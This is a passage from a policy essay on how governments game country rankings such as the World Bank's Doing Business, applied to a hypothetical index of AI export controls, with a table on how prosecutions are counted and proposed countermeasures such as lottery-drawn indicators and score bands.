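The World Bank hoped to stop countries competing for rank by not publishing an overall Business Ready ranking. In Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*, an interviewee explains that the design avoids rankings that encourage unhealthy competition. But anyone can average the three scores, as the Bank itself does in some of its charts. In The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026), a Philippine official welcomes the country's 53rd place out of 101, and The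 New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings* uses a similar calculation to rank African countries.

### Four kinds of manipulation

The easiest way to manipulate a ranking is to pass a law and not enforce it. For AI exports, a state could require permits for AI servers, then approve every application and inspect no shipments. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found a gap between rules and practice that shows how common unenforced laws are, though not that governments intended to deceive anyone. A poor state may lack inspectors. Whatever the motive, an index can give few or no points for a law until there is evidence that officials use it, such as refused permits or inspected shipments.

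Governments can also withhold or alter data. The IMF censured Argentina in 2013 for supplying inaccurate figures on inflation and economic growth. With an export index, a customs service might stop announcing seizures, or record AI servers under a broader heading for computers. A growing gap between a country's figures and those of its trading partners would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of manipulation. Penalising a country on suspicion is dangerous, as Djankov did with Azerbaijan when the staff's check largely failed to support his suspicion.

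Pressure on the index's authors is harder to define, because governments are entitled to point out mistakes. Indian officials openly lobbied the Doing Business team with a list of their reforms, which gave the team facts it could check. Asking for a particular rank is pressure, and so is linking the rank to money or access. For example, a government might offer an export index's authors rare customs data if they show it the draft scores first. A series of late corrections in the same direction is one warning sign. If each correction were equally likely to raise or lower a country's score, ten in a row would all raise it only about once in 1,000 times.

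The fourth kind is relabelling or rerouting activity so that it counts elsewhere or not at all. The plan to add Hong Kong to China's data, which the Bank dropped, was an attempt at relabelling. There seems to be no well-documented case of a government rerouting trade to improve its place in an index, but companies already reroute trade to get round export rules. For example, surveillance technology reached Bangladesh through resellers in Hungary and Thailand.

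A government that wanted a better export score could encourage its spyware companies to sell through a subsidiary in a neighbouring country. Suppose its recorded sales to abusive buyers fall from 50 to 10 a year while its neighbour's rise from 5 to 45. The total is still 55, so the region is no safer. Companies could also switch between categories of export, for example by renting out chips they used to ship or publishing a model's weights instead of selling access to it. Index builders should therefore check totals for groups of neighbouring countries and related products before they treat a fall as an improvement.

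### Counting prosecutions

An index that lowers a country's score for prosecutions puts it at a disadvantage for being open, as the Global Index on Responsible AI probably does to the Netherlands by penalizing documented misuse. It also gives governments a reason to stop looking for diversions. The table compares two policies that a hypothetical country could adopt. Serious enforcement raises the share of diversions the country catches from 10% to 50% and deters some smugglers. Foreign investigators find a quarter of the successful diversions under either policy.

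| | Little enforcement | Serious enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted diversions | 40 | 24 |
| Caught and prosecuted by the state | 4 | 12 |
| Successful diversions | 36 | 12 |
| Successful diversions found by foreigners | 9 | 3 |
| State's share of all known cases | 31% | 80% |

Serious enforcement cuts successful diversions by two thirds but triples the number of prosecutions. If an index deducts points for each prosecution, a government gets its best score by leaving smugglers alone. Rewarding prosecutions would instead encourage inflated counts, because prosecutors could split one network into five cases or charge minor couriers while the organisers stay free.

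The state's share of all known cases, in the last row, partly avoids both problems. It rises when the state catches more smugglers and falls when foreigners find diversions that it missed. But a state that nobody else investigates would score 100% after a single prosecution, so the index should use the share only where foreign investigators are active. It should also count each network once.

### Countermeasures and their costs

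Measures of outcomes are harder to manipulate than measures of laws, because a government has to change what happens or hide it. The outcomes of AI exports, though, are mostly secret and often come to light years later. The closest equivalent to the Bank's surveys of firms would be an anonymous survey of freight companies and data centre operators about how often they receive suspicious orders. Such a survey would work badly in small countries, where there might be only three data centre operators and officials could easily guess who had said what.

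A scored country's government also has difficulty altering data from abroad, such as trading partners' customs records and foreign court cases. Using sources from several countries reduces the bias from each investigator's priorities, but the index builder will still know little about routes that no foreign government cares about.

Another approach is to choose the indicators at random after the scoring period ends. The builder could publish a pool of 60 possible indicators in advance, then draw 20 of them by public lottery. A government would have to improve on all 60, which is close to real reform, while the builder would pay to collect data on only 20. The drawback is that random selection adds noise to the scores. If a country's scores on the 60 indicators have a standard deviation of 25 points, its average would typically move by about five points from one draw to the next, even if nothing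 in the country had changed. In Doing Business, a single point changed China's rank by seven places. The builder could reduce the noise by keeping the most important indicators every year and drawing only the rest.

If the indicators stayed secret permanently, nobody outside could replicate or challenge the score. A better option is to deposit the list of indicators with an outside body before the scoring period starts and publish it afterwards with the data. But even under temporary secrecy, a government that wants to improve can't tell what the index will measure, and each indicator can surprise governments only once. There is a stronger case for delaying the release of details that would help smugglers, such as which ports rarely inspect servers.

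Grouping countries into bands reduces the reward for small score gains. If 200 countries were spread evenly between 0 and 100, a country that gained one point would overtake about two others in a ranking. With five bands of 20 points, a one-point gain would change the band of only the eight countries just below a boundary. Those eight would have a very strong motive to find an extra point, particularly if the band determined how many chips they could buy. Bands also work only if the publisher withholds the exact scores, which makes the index harder to replicate, or persuades people not to rank countries by them.

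The boundaries between bands should be set at fixed scores, not by dividing the countries into fifths. Much of the trouble over China's rank arose because its score had improved while its position had worsened, and the same can happen when a country's band depends on how other countries do. There is little evidence for the argument, made by some supporters of Doing Business, that removing the ranks would make it useless. The full ranking of 2006 had only a modest effect beyond the existing trend, and the investor experiment did not test bands.

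A right of reply corrects real mistakes but favours governments with staff to spare. Suppose coders make ten errors on each country, five too generous and five too harsh, each worth one point. A well-staffed government will report only the harsh ones and gain five points on a poor state that never replies. Whenever the builder accepts a correction, someone should therefore recheck the country's favourable answers just as carefully. The builder should also set a closing date for evidence, publish each request with the decision on it, and show nobody outside the team the ranks before publication. In 2017 the Bank president's office received China's draft rank 20 days before the report came out.

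### The authors' own interests

The people who build an index also have governments, employers and funders with a stake in the result. Chinese public money funded the research behind the AGILE Index, which ranks China first for AI governance. An American export index that counted chips smuggled into China but left out licensed American sales of surveillance tools would deserve the same suspicion. So would one that copied the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of diversion-risk countries, since the agency's job is to enforce American controls. A developer that sells access to closed models would gain from an index that treated every open-weight release as harmful, and a chip maker might gain from one that ignored rented computing power.

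Disclosing funders lets readers look for bias, but it wouldn't have prevented the changes to Doing Business, because China's shareholding in the World Bank and the Bank's sale of advice were already public knowledge. Machen and colleagues recommend stronger protection, including written procedures, regular outside audits and rules that shield staff from senior managers and member countries. The publisher of an export index should also refuse to sell advice to governments it scores, give staff contracts that last beyond a single edition, and provide a way to report pressure to someone outside the organisation. These measures are expensive, and a small research group that gives up consulting income may become more dependent on a single donor.

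The authors should apply the same rules to their own country as to others. A team with no ties to that country or the main funders could score it from the same evidence, and the index could publish both results. The choice of definition can also decide a country's position before anyone collects data, so an American team, for example, should publish where the United States would rank under each definition it rejected.
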